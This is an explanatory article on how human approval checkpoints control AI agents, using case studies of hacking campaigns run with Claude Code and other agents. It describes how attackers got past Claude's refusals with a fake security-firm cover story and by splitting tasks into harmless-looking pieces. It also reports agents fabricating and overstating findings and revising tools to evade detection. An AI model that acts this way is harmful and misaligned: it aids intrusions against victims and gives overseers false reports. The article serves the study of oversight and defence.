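# Which human approval checkpoints give real control over AI agents: evidence from misuse campaigns and ordinary deployments

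## What an approval checkpoint is and how to tell whether it works

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Companies use agents to write programs, file expenses and answer mail, and hackers use them to break into networks. Both usually keep some of the decisions for themselves. An approval checkpoint is a point where the agent must wait for a person's decision before it continues. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such checkpoints in 15 of the 21 working agent systems they examined.

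A checkpoint can sit almost anywhere in a chain of actions. The places that matter most are the choice of target and plan, each individual action, the step from looking at a system to changing it, the use of passwords and other credentials, and the release of data.

### How an agent works, and why nobody approves every step

An AI agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs input from a person, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes agents this way and gives the example of an employee handing over the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap and the agent doesn't have the cap on record,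 it may pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

An AI agent's model only produces output, mostly text. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and has effects outside itself. To send an email, for example, the model writes a request and the harness carries it out. Such an action is called a tool call, and a checkpoint belongs between the request and its execution. A line in the agent's instructions, such as "always ask before sending", is much weaker than a checkpoint because it works only as long as the model follows it. Wang and colleagues compare relying on such lines to asking the agent to promise to behave.

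Permissions are the rules about which tools, files and systems the agent may touch, and they determine what the harness will carry out. In Anthropic's products, a user can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can be free to read a calendar but need approval to send an invitation. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems, and they determine what those systems will accept from the agent. An agent with an administrator's password can do anything that password gives it access to do.

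A permission is an approval given in advance for a whole class of actions, and most of an agent's actions have to be approved this way. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, command and external call. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, cite one coding agent that ran for 25 hours and others that ran for days. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, that person will spend more than eight hours supervising work they handed over to save time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switch to a mode that approves everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Others keep answering the prompts but stop reading them. This loss of attention after many similar requests is called approval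 fatigue.

### The parts of a checkpoint

Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted protocol for what happens while an agent waits for a person. So two vendors can both advertise "human approval" and mean quite different things by it.

The bluntest checkpoints trigger on every action. Others trigger only when an action would leave a sandbox (a walled-off area where the agent can work freely), when it matches a list of dangerous commands, when software rates the risk as high, or when the agent signals low confidence. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that request approval before the action from systems that let the agent act and then show a person the result before committing it. The trigger determines which harmful actions a person has a chance to refuse. A list of dangerous commands misses any that nobody thought to include, and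 a trigger that looks at single actions can miss harm that comes from a sequence. Luo and Leon-Garcia give the example of a database read, acceptable on its own, followed by a message to an outside party.

A checkpoint also depends on what the approver sees. According to Wang and colleagues, some products ask "Allow this action?" and give no context. Many show the raw command on one line, which is not always better. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing a plain-language summary, a colour for how hard the action is to undo, and the agent's reasons for proposing it. Some experimental evidence supports showing more. In the study behind *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026),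 most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the relevant history. Stating the consequence as well was associated with a further reduction, though that estimate is very uncertain, and a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers.

The decision at a checkpoint may come from the user who started the task, a colleague with authority over that kind of action, or an automated reviewer, which is a separate AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype, it came from a script. They ran three applications 50 times each, with averages of 17 to 32 tool calls and 1 to 9 human-review checkpoints per run, and the script approved every request so that the runs could finish unattended. The logs label these decisions as the script's. Without that label, they would look like a record of diligent supervision, because they show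 each checkpoint sending a request and receiving a decision before work resumed. In half of the runs, the researchers showed the agents tools that the agents had no permission to use. The agents proposed 187 out-of-bounds actions in those runs, and permission checks in the surrounding software blocked all of them.

The approver also needs time to respond, and the system needs a rule for what happens when the approver doesn't answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause until it gets an answer. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the agent OpenClaw, describes a user who ran it on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared. That user kept a browser window open and authorised each step by hand. If the agent had treated no answer as approval, the missing dialogs would have removed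 the checkpoint, possibly without anyone noticing.

What happens after the decision matters as much. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a careful checkpoint. The system saves the exact request, sends it to the designated approver and suspends that line of work, though the agent may continue with other tasks. If the approver agrees, the system restores the saved request and runs it unchanged, so the action taken is the one the approver saw. If the approver refuses, the agent receives a refusal with the reason.

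Many products are looser than this about both approvals and denials. Wang and colleagues found that the most common design in working systems lets the user make an approval permanent or extend it to the whole session, and each such approval widens what the agent can do without asking again. A denial may also fail to hold. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can reach the same result another way.

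### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, called for such control over every individual attack. A later paper from the group (Article 36, 2016) explained that the word "meaningful" is needed because a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

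An approval checkpoint gives real control over an agent if the approver would probably refuse a harmful action and the refusal would stop it. The checkpoint is a rubber stamp if the approver would let a harmful action through almost as readily as a harmless one. It is not much better if the agent can get around refusals, even when the approver is alert.

Neither conditional is certain to hold. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found mixed results in the research on whether people catch automated systems' errors, even as legislators write human oversight into law.

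### Coverage, catch rate and enforcement

It helps to put numbers on this. The formula below is this reference's own bookkeeping, not an established metric:

**chance of stopping a harmful action = coverage × catch rate × enforcement rate**

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach the checkpoint. The catch rate is the share of those actions that the approver refuses. The enforcement rate is the share of those refusals that stop the action. Each is conditional on the one before, so the three can be multiplied.

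If a hypothetical agent attempts 100 harmful actions at a checkpoint with 80% coverage, a 50% catch rate and a 95% enforcement rate, 80 actions reach the approver, who refuses 40. Of those refusals, 38 hold, so the checkpoint stops 38% of the harmful actions. Of the 62 that go through, 20 never reached the approver, 40 were approved, and 2 went ahead despite a refusal. Perfect enforcement would stop only two more. An approver who caught every harmful action would raise the total stopped to 76, with enforcement still at 95%.

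The result cannot exceed the smallest of the three rates. For example, even a skilled reviewer who sees a tenth of the harmful actions can stop at most a tenth of them.

The rates also affect one another. Suppose the operator (the person or organisation running the agent) responds to the 20 actions that nobody saw by sending every action for approval. Coverage rises to 100%, but the approver now faces many more prompts. If fatigue lowers the catch rate from 50% to 35%, the checkpoint stops about 33% of the harm, less than before. Whether fatigue has that large an effect is an empirical question, but the example shows why asking for approval more often is not automatically safer.

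Published figures can give a misleading result in the formula, because all three rates have to describe the same harmful actions. A catch rate from an experiment with obvious attacks doesn't apply to actions that an attacker has disguised as routine maintenance. Multiplying that rate by a coverage figure from a different setting gives a number that doesn't describe any real checkpoint.

The formula also leaves out how much legitimate work the approver blocks. An approver who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% but leaves the agent unable to do anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that an interface has not succeeded if it reduces unsafe approvals by provoking blanket rejection. Judging an approver therefore also requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses.

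Psychologists have a standard tool for this pair of numbers, signal detection theory, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with people checking AI-assisted work for errors, gives the usual formula for sensitivity:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

Here H is the hit rate (called the catch rate above), FA is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) states that when d′ is zero, the detector cannot distinguish signal from noise. An approver with a d′ of zero is strictly a rubber stamp, even if the log shows some refusals. For example, an approver who refuses 5% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of zero.

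### Why a high approval rate proves little

The easiest figure for companies to collect is the approval rate, the share of all requests that are approved. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve requests without checking them, because harmful requests may be rare.

Imagine 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful:

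| Approver | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Never reads | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches everything, but overcautious | 10 | 60 | 93% |
| Refuses 7% at random | 0.7 on average | 69.3 on average | 93% |

The perfect approver and the one who never reads have approval rates one percentage point apart. The two approvers with a 93% approval rate differ in usefulness as much as they reasonably could.

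The approval rate becomes informative once the share of harmful requests is known. If 20% of requests were harmful and the approver said yes to 93% of all requests, then at least 13 in every 100 requests were harmful and approved, and the catch rate can't be above 35%. If only 1% were harmful, the same approval rate would be consistent with catching all of them or none. A run of approvals also doesn't show that the user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

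The rarity of harm also affects when a good approver should object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* includes the textbook rule, in which the evidence needed depends on how likely harm is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If 1 request in 100 is harmful and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the approver should refuse only when the evidence is at least 99 times as probable under "harmful" as under "harmless". If letting a harmful request through is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, any evidence that leans towards harm is enough. An approver may therefore be right to allow nearly every request to read a file, though doing the same with requests to delete a company's database would be reckless.

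To find out which kind of approver a checkpoint has, someone has to establish which requests were harmful, either by planting some in advance or by reviewing the record afterwards, and then count how many of those the approver refused.

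## Where the GTG-1002 hackers kept human approval

In September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. It attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at up to four.

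Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic said humans made "perhaps 4-6" decisions per hacking campaign. A campaign here seems to mean the attack on one target, since the operators started each campaign by entering a target.

The GTG-1002 operators had strong reasons to automate as much as they could, and no law or company policy made them keep a person involved. They still had the agent stop at a few points for a person to decide what happened next. For them, an action was worth refusing if it would waste effort, expose them or rely on a false report from the agent, not because it would harm their victims. Their approvals are therefore evidence of how people control an agent for their own purposes, whatever those are.

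### From choosing a target to moving through the network

Before the first campaign, people had to build software that split an attack into tasks, gave the tasks to copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Anthropic calls this software the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described building it as the hardest part of the system. Once the framework existed, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

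The operator's choice of target was the only decision in the sequence made before Claude had done anything, and everything later depended on it. But Claude chose most of what to look at inside each target organisation. It surveyed several organisations in parallel, catalogued hundreds of services and picked out the systems likely to be valuable.

Claude might have refused at this stage, since Anthropic trains it to refuse such work. The operators got it to cooperate by posing as a legitimate security firm. The framework also gave Claude the work in pieces that each looked harmless, so only the operators could see the whole plan.

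Claude reported back after its survey, and Klein told CyberScoop that a person reviewed the findings before it began testing the target's defences. But in the full report's worked example, Claude goes from the survey to finding a weakness and preparing a way to use it before the operator does anything. Perhaps the operators supervised Claude more closely on some targets than on others, or perhaps Klein was simplifying. The sources name five human decisions if this review is included, and four if it is not.

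The operator's next approval was for the break-in. In Anthropic's example, Claude works for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. The operator reviews the findings and approves the break-in after the third of Claude's five tasks, when Claude has already tested the way in against the target and written a report on it. Claude then enters the network and starts to explore.

This approval was an important control because a refusal would have stopped Claude from breaking in, assuming it obeyed. However, the test had already touched the target's systems, so a refusal could not undo any alarm it had set off. The approval also covered looking around inside, because the table shows no second decision between getting in and doing that. Since the 1 to 4 hours cover all five tasks, the operator approved the break-in partway through that time.

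Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the network, but Anthropic's account is unclear about how much human approval it needed to use them. The overview lists "authorizing use of harvested credentials for lateral movement" among the human decisions. Lateral movement means going from one compromised system to others in the same network. People have a smaller role in the more detailed description. There, Claude tested the credentials across the systems it had found, worked out which credentials gave access to which systems, and moved between them by itself. People reviewed the collected credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems".

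The two versions describe quite different checkpoints. Testing a stolen password means logging in with it, so in the detailed version the approval came after Claude had already used the credentials widely. The operator then decided only about access to a few particularly sensitive systems. Anthropic doesn't say who decided which systems counted as particularly sensitive. If Claude did, the operator would never have been asked about a sensitive system that Claude failed to recognise as one.

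It is also unclear what made Claude wait at any of these points. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said that the models "still requested approval" before the break-in, the use of credentials and the final decisions about data. The framework may have blocked the next step until someone answered, or Claude may only have been following instructions to ask. The full report describes a framework that "autonomously progressed" through the phases of an attack, which makes the mechanism harder to determine. No source reports that Claude carried on after an operator refused, or that anyone checked for such a case.

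### What the last approval still controlled

The final human decision concerned stolen data: how much to take and what to keep. Anthropic illustrates it with the theft of a database, in a table that gives Claude 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. This time the operator's part comes at the very end. Before it, Claude had done the following, in this order:

1. logged in with stolen credentials
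2. worked out how the database was organised
3. extracted account details
4. identified the most powerful accounts
5. created a new account for getting back in later
6. downloaded the complete results to a "local system"
7. searched the data for anything useful
8. sorted it by sensitivity and value
9. written a summary report

The operator reviewed the findings and approved the "final exfiltration targets" three steps after the download. This order is odd, because exfiltration means taking data out of the system or organisation it belongs to.

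What the operator's approval controlled depends on where the "local system" was. If it was the hackers' own machine, the data had already left the victim's network, and the operator was deciding what to keep, what to study further and perhaps what to pass on. The phrase "scope and retention" in Anthropic's overview fits that reading fairly well. Alternatively, Claude may have gathered the data on a machine inside the victim's network, ready to send. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, describes the second case, with the data collected on local systems first and the operator approving the summary before anything left. But MITRE was working from Anthropic's account, so its entry is an interpretation rather than independent evidence.

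In either case, some of the data had probably left the victim's network before the approval. Claude runs on servers outside that network, so it can't sort a company's secrets by value without receiving at least some of them. Anthropic observed that far more data went into Claude than text came out, and took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information.

The theft was largely over by this point, so a refusal would have come late for the victim. The intruders had already read the database and created an account they could use to return. Under the checkpoint formula, coverage of both actions was zero because neither waited for approval. The decision may still have helped the operators choose which data to take, since a large transfer can attract attention and somebody has to store and read the data.

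Claude kept records without needing approval. Its notes let one operator take over from another, and Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its lasting access to other teams. A person presumably decided on that handover, but Anthropic doesn't include it in its list of approvals.

### How much attention the approvals took

From the two examples, we can roughly estimate how much human time a campaign needed. For the last column below, we assume that the shorter reviews went with the shorter stretches of work.

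| Example | Claude's work | Operator's review | Review per hour of Claude's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 2–2.5 minutes |
| Taking a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 2.5–3.3 minutes |

If the other decisions took about as long as the average of these two examples, each took 3.5 to 15 minutes. A campaign against one organisation would then have needed roughly 14 minutes of a person's attention for four quick decisions, or 90 minutes for six slow ones.

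For 30 targets, that comes to between 7 and 45 hours. The true figure is probably towards the lower end or below it, because most of the intrusions failed and would not have reached the later approvals. One person would have had time for even 45 hours of this work. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Anthropic detected the operation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The estimate is therefore at least compatible with Graham's view, which he called preliminary, that one operator using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team.

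This account of the human labour is incomplete. It omits the work of building the framework, for example. Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", but in the two examples the reviews make up only about 3 to 5% of the combined time. Either the operators did substantial work besides approving things, or Anthropic measured effort by something other than time.

The reported review times may also overstate how long the operators spent reviewing Claude's work. Anthropic could see the requests that reached Claude but not what the operators did between them, and it doesn't explain how it arrived at the times. The obvious method would be to measure the gap between Claude's report and the operator's next instruction, but an operator running several campaigns might have spent much of a ten-minute gap on something else.

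Whatever the exact figures, nobody was checking individual actions. At its busiest, Claude was making several requests per second. The operator approved a stage of the attack based on a summary that Claude had written.

### Why the operators had to check Claude's reports

Claude's summaries were often wrong. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported having got into an internal system when it hadn't, and that this exaggeration was "what required the human review". He paraphrased the operators as telling Claude, among other things, "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

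Errors like these waste a lot of work when an agent runs for hours without supervision, because it builds each step on the one before. If Claude reported access to a system it had never entered, everything it then planned to do there was useless. A person who caught the mistake at the next pause kept the agent from wasting the remaining hours. This is a reason to put the pauses between stages, before the agent builds on a false result.

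Some of the false claims were easy to catch, since an operator can test a password in less than a minute. Recognising that a supposedly secret document has been on the company's website for years takes more knowledge. Something Claude had left out would be hardest to catch, because an operator who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it. A review of 2 to 10 minutes could plausibly catch the first kind of error and some of the second. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the need to validate results took up the operators' time and made the operation less effective.

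The hackers checked whether the agent's work was any good. An operator can be strict about that and still approve anything likely to get results, however much damage it does. Reviews for quality and reviews for harm occur at the same point in the sequence and look identical in a log.

The operators' reason for keeping the approvals could also weaken. If they stopped Claude mainly because they couldn't trust its reports, a more reliable model would give them less reason to stop it. Later attackers did not all keep the same pauses. But greater reliability doesn't settle which organisation to attack or which secrets a government wants. Those decisions depend on the operators' aims, so they would be the last ones the operators had reason to give up.

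### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers began criticising the report within a day of its publication in November 2025. They most often complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that let other people look for the same intruder in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained no actionable intelligence and that its techniques were all off-the-shelf. A critic quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said little of the information was verifiable. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that Anthropic had not answered the site's technical questions, and quoted another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff".

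Anthropic replied that it had shared the indicators privately. Klein said they had gone to technology firms, research labs and others with information-sharing agreements, and Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic had left defenders with nothing, but it doesn't help outsiders check the story, and none of the recipients has publicly confirmed the sequence of approvals.

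Almost everything known about the operation therefore comes from one company, which sells the product involved. A columnist for SC Media pointed out that major disclosures of state espionage usually come with government coordination, statements from victims and independent analysis. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. The charge that the disclosure was marketing is harder to assess. Anthropic may well like to advertise how capable its model is, but it also told customers that a hostile state had misused the model for up to two weeks before anyone noticed.

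The 80 to 90% figure drew particular suspicion. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why attackers should get what they want from these models 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. Anthropic's own tests that autumn gave him some support. CyberScoop reported that the company had found a "critical gap" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to carry out mostly autonomous operations from start to finish.

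The framework probably explains part of the GTG-1002 operators' results. In a study that Anthropic described in 2025, none of the models tested could complete a multistage attack on any of ten simulated networks by itself, but models with a purpose-built toolkit succeeded on nine. The operators had put most of their labour into building something comparable, so their results needn't match those of a person typing requests into a chatbot. That work also answers the complaint that they used off-the-shelf tools, which, as Lawfare observed, are what one would expect such a group to use.

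The percentage is still hard to interpret because Anthropic is inconsistent about what it is a percentage of. The full report applies it to "tactical operations", the shorter post to the campaign, and Graham to the campaign's tasks. An automated survey of a network can generate hundreds of requests, while choosing the target takes one line of typing. If each request counts as one action and so does choosing the target, the AI's share will be very large even when the person makes every important decision. Anthropic also relied partly on the speed of the requests as evidence of autonomy, but the shorter post first gave that speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had to correct the day after publication.

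*Ars Technica* also questioned what the automation had achieved. Four successes out of about 30 targets would be a rate of 13%, and nobody knows how a conventional team would have done against the same organisations. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group hoping to stay hidden would hardly choose an American company's model, and suggested that the hackers may have wanted to be seen. If she is right, this operation may be a poor guide to how such groups work when they want secrecy.

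In a separate case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking hacker who let an agent look for targets and weaknesses on its own, while the attacks with confirmed impact involved manual work. This makes it more believable that GTG-1002 divided the work in a similar way, though it can't confirm the details.

If the doubts about Claude's autonomy are right, people did more of the work than Anthropic believes, and four to six human decisions per campaign is too low a count. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure but noted that it left open how often humans had to intervene. Anthropic also hasn't published a count of how often the operators said no, though they presumably did some of the time, since Klein's paraphrase of them includes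 "Don't continue".

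## How later attack campaigns kept or dropped human approval

The GTG-1002 operators made four to six decisions per target. Some other attackers steered their agent with one request after another, while others wrote instructions once and let the agent run for hours or days. In most documented cases a person still decided, at least roughly, whom to attack, but far fewer operators are known to have approved each break-in.

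### Directing an agent without approving its actions

A few months before GTG-1002, a criminal used Claude Code to steal organisations' data, then threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls this operation GTG-2002. It may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

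Anthropic has described the human role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. When it compared the case with GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". But its original report said that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Jacob Klein of Anthropic went further, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat*.

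Both descriptions could be true of someone who directs an agent but doesn't approve its actions. Claude received a file of the criminal's standing instructions with every interaction. The file contained a cover story about authorised security testing, the criminal's preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Anthropic also published mock-ups of Claude's session summaries. In one, the user has dropped several commercial targets to focus on a government financial institution and has asked for particular kinds of records. In another, the user has switched off confirmations and wants Claude to start on the next victim as soon as it finishes with the current one.

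If the mock-ups are accurate, the person directed the agent by deciding what to ask for next. An agent that stops after finishing each request gives its operator a chance to change course, even if it never asks permission. The operator then has a lot of influence over the general direction but almost none over what the agent does while carrying out each request.

It is less clear whether a person approved the ransom demands. Claude analysed victims' finances to work out suitable amounts and wrote "profit plans" with several options, such as blackmailing the organisation or selling its data. A list of options suggests that a person chose between them, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

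### Editing the instructions instead of approving the work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators had built workflows that automated much of the job, from preparing their tools to stealing data, and they stepped in mainly to edit the workflows' instruction files.

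Editing an instruction file resembles setting a permission, because one decision covers every later run. This saves a lot of attention, but the person has to foresee problems instead of recognising them as they come up. If security products detected the group's tools, for example, agents revised the tools until they went undetected and then prepared them for use again.

Humans still made some of the decisions in the GTG-20006 campaign. Anthropic uses it as its example of an operation with "a human making each individual targeting decision", and cites it when saying that humans still reviewed the stolen data. But Anthropic also lists the group among those that ran scheduled jobs with no human involvement, in this case to keep stolen access working and collect victims' files. The operators seem to have picked the victims themselves and left the repetitive work to software, so giving the whole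 campaign a single level of autonomy would be misleading.

GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic found that the group's information gathering and vulnerability research "kept operating while its owners were away". Thirteen agents gathered material from public websites on a schedule. Others looked for unknown vulnerabilities in security products and tested their ideas on copies of those products in the group's own lab. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible vulnerabilities in a month. The operators spent their time on development, on using the results and on live intrusions.

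Errors in most of the unattended work would therefore have done the group little harm. A failed test on a lab copy wastes some computing time, while a mistake inside a victim's network can end the operation. This fits the idea that attackers pay attention where mistakes would hurt them.

GTG-10007 doesn't fit perfectly, though, because it also ran continuous surveys of real organisations, including foreign governments. A person had supplied the starting sectors, but the software used the findings from each round to add targets for the next. Anthropic also reports that the group confined its hands-on work to victims in China, but that it took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If both statements are correct, agents carried out that theft with little direct human involvement.

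GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group in the same report, used two arrangements side by side. In one, the operator kept a file for each target that defined what the agents should work on, and the agents' findings were tested a second time before going into a report. In the other, unsupervised agents looked for weaknesses in live systems and exploited them in the same run. Anthropic places GTG-50020 among the operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human input.

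Anthropic concludes that humans in its cases have kept "the decisions that matter most to them", and lists choosing targets, making money from the findings and reviewing results. It does not list approving the break-in, although that was one of the clearest checkpoints in GTG-1002.

### The six-hour campaign

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (September 2026) describes a faster operation. Attackers who apparently wanted money collected thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours.

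The human contribution came at the start. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud systems and then assembled the automated framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, gives the same order. But according to the opening of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attackers also used AI agents for the first break-in, so it is uncertain how much of it a person did. In all the accounts, planning, building and running the campaign took place within the six hours.

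ITPro reports that once the campaign was running, the agents managed the search and fixed problems "without manual intervention". A person could still have looked at interim results. The GTG-1002 operators' reviews took between 2 and 20 minutes, so even six reviews of that length would have fitted into an afternoon. But checking 2,000 credentials individually, at 30 seconds each, would have taken almost 17 hours, so any human review must have covered batches, samples or summaries.

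### Who chose exploit_agent's targets

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) makes the strongest claim about autonomy. Google's researchers found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that looks for weaknesses in popular web software and tries to break in through them. Google said attackers were using such tools "without a human in the loop for the first time". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion.

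Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, made a narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). She called the case the first example her team had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding a weakness, writing the code to use it, and gaining access. Her list doesn't include choosing victims or deciding what to do with stolen data.

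A person certainly set the system up. Otto describes a configuration file with Russian comments showing the user where to enter the keys for "auto-exploitation". Someone had to fill in that file, which amounted to approving every break-in that followed.

A person probably set the general direction too. Records on the server suggested that the operator was targeting French websites in media, entertainment and education. Popular web software is used worldwide, so if the system had attacked every weak site it found, its victims should have been more scattered. It's possible that the software happened to be common among French broadcasters and schools, or that the operator started from someone else's list, but a human preference is the simplest explanation. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from traces of the targeting and not from a recorded order, and it doesn't show how the system picked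 individual sites.

It's also unclear how well the system worked. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, adds that Google hasn't confirmed that all the French targets were compromised, and that such tools still make mistakes. Lazzaroni concludes that fully autonomous attacks are not yet an established fact. "No human in the loop" is a fair description of the steps from weakness to break-in, but probably not of the whole operation.

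In other cases, agents have taken over more of the targeting. In August 2026, attackers compromised installations of PaperCut, an Australian print-management product, in a campaign against hundreds of organisations. Information Age reports that they used language models to compile the target lists. A person may still have chosen to target PaperCut, which limited the possible victims to its customers.

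The Chinese-speaking hacker whom Unit 42 investigated let an agent choose even which product to attack. In a session from May 2026, the agent began with one product, judged it a poor prospect after its attempts failed, compared ten families of software and settled on another. It then sampled about 100 of 25,209 possible systems in China, examined roughly 40 and tried to break into the three running vulnerable versions. All of those attempts failed. Unit 42 recovered no input from the operator after the initial task. That doesn't prove there was none, but the agent's notes suggest that it made these choices itself.

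### Which decisions stayed with people

The dates in the table are those of the activity where the sources give them. "Probably" marks an inference.

| Campaign | Date | Decisions people kept | Decisions they handed over | Source of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-2002 | Mid-2025 | Overall aim, changes of target, probably how to profit | How to break in, what to take, proposed ransoms | Anthropic, from use of Claude |
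| GTG-1002 | September 2025 | Target, break-in, access to some systems, final selection of data | Most of the work between those points | Anthropic, from use of Claude |
| GTG-20006 | Disrupted December 2025 to August 2026 | Each target, edits to instructions, review of stolen data | Revising tools, keeping access, routine collection | Anthropic, from use of Claude |
| GTG-10007 | Disrupted December 2025 to August 2026 | Starting sectors, use of results, part of the live intrusions | Lab research, public collection, widening the target list | Anthropic, from use of Claude |
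| Six-hour campaign | Second quarter of 2026 | Prompt and instructions, probably the first break-in | Search for credentials, troubleshooting, collection | Google's investigators, through ITPro and SiliconANGLE |
| Unit 42's case | May 2026 | Initial task, separate manual attacks | Product to attack, individual targets, when to give up | Unit 42, from the hacker's exposed server |
| exploit_agent | Reported November 2026 | Set-up, probably the focus on French sites | Finding weaknesses, breaking in | Google, through Otto and Information Age, from an exposed server |

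The table doesn't show a steady decline in human approval. GTG-2002's operator had apparently switched off confirmations before any of the other campaigns began, and GTG-20006's operators were still choosing individual targets a year later. The cases are also a poor sample for measuring a trend, because Anthropic states that those in its 2026 report aren't typical misuse and that it selected the most notable and novel.

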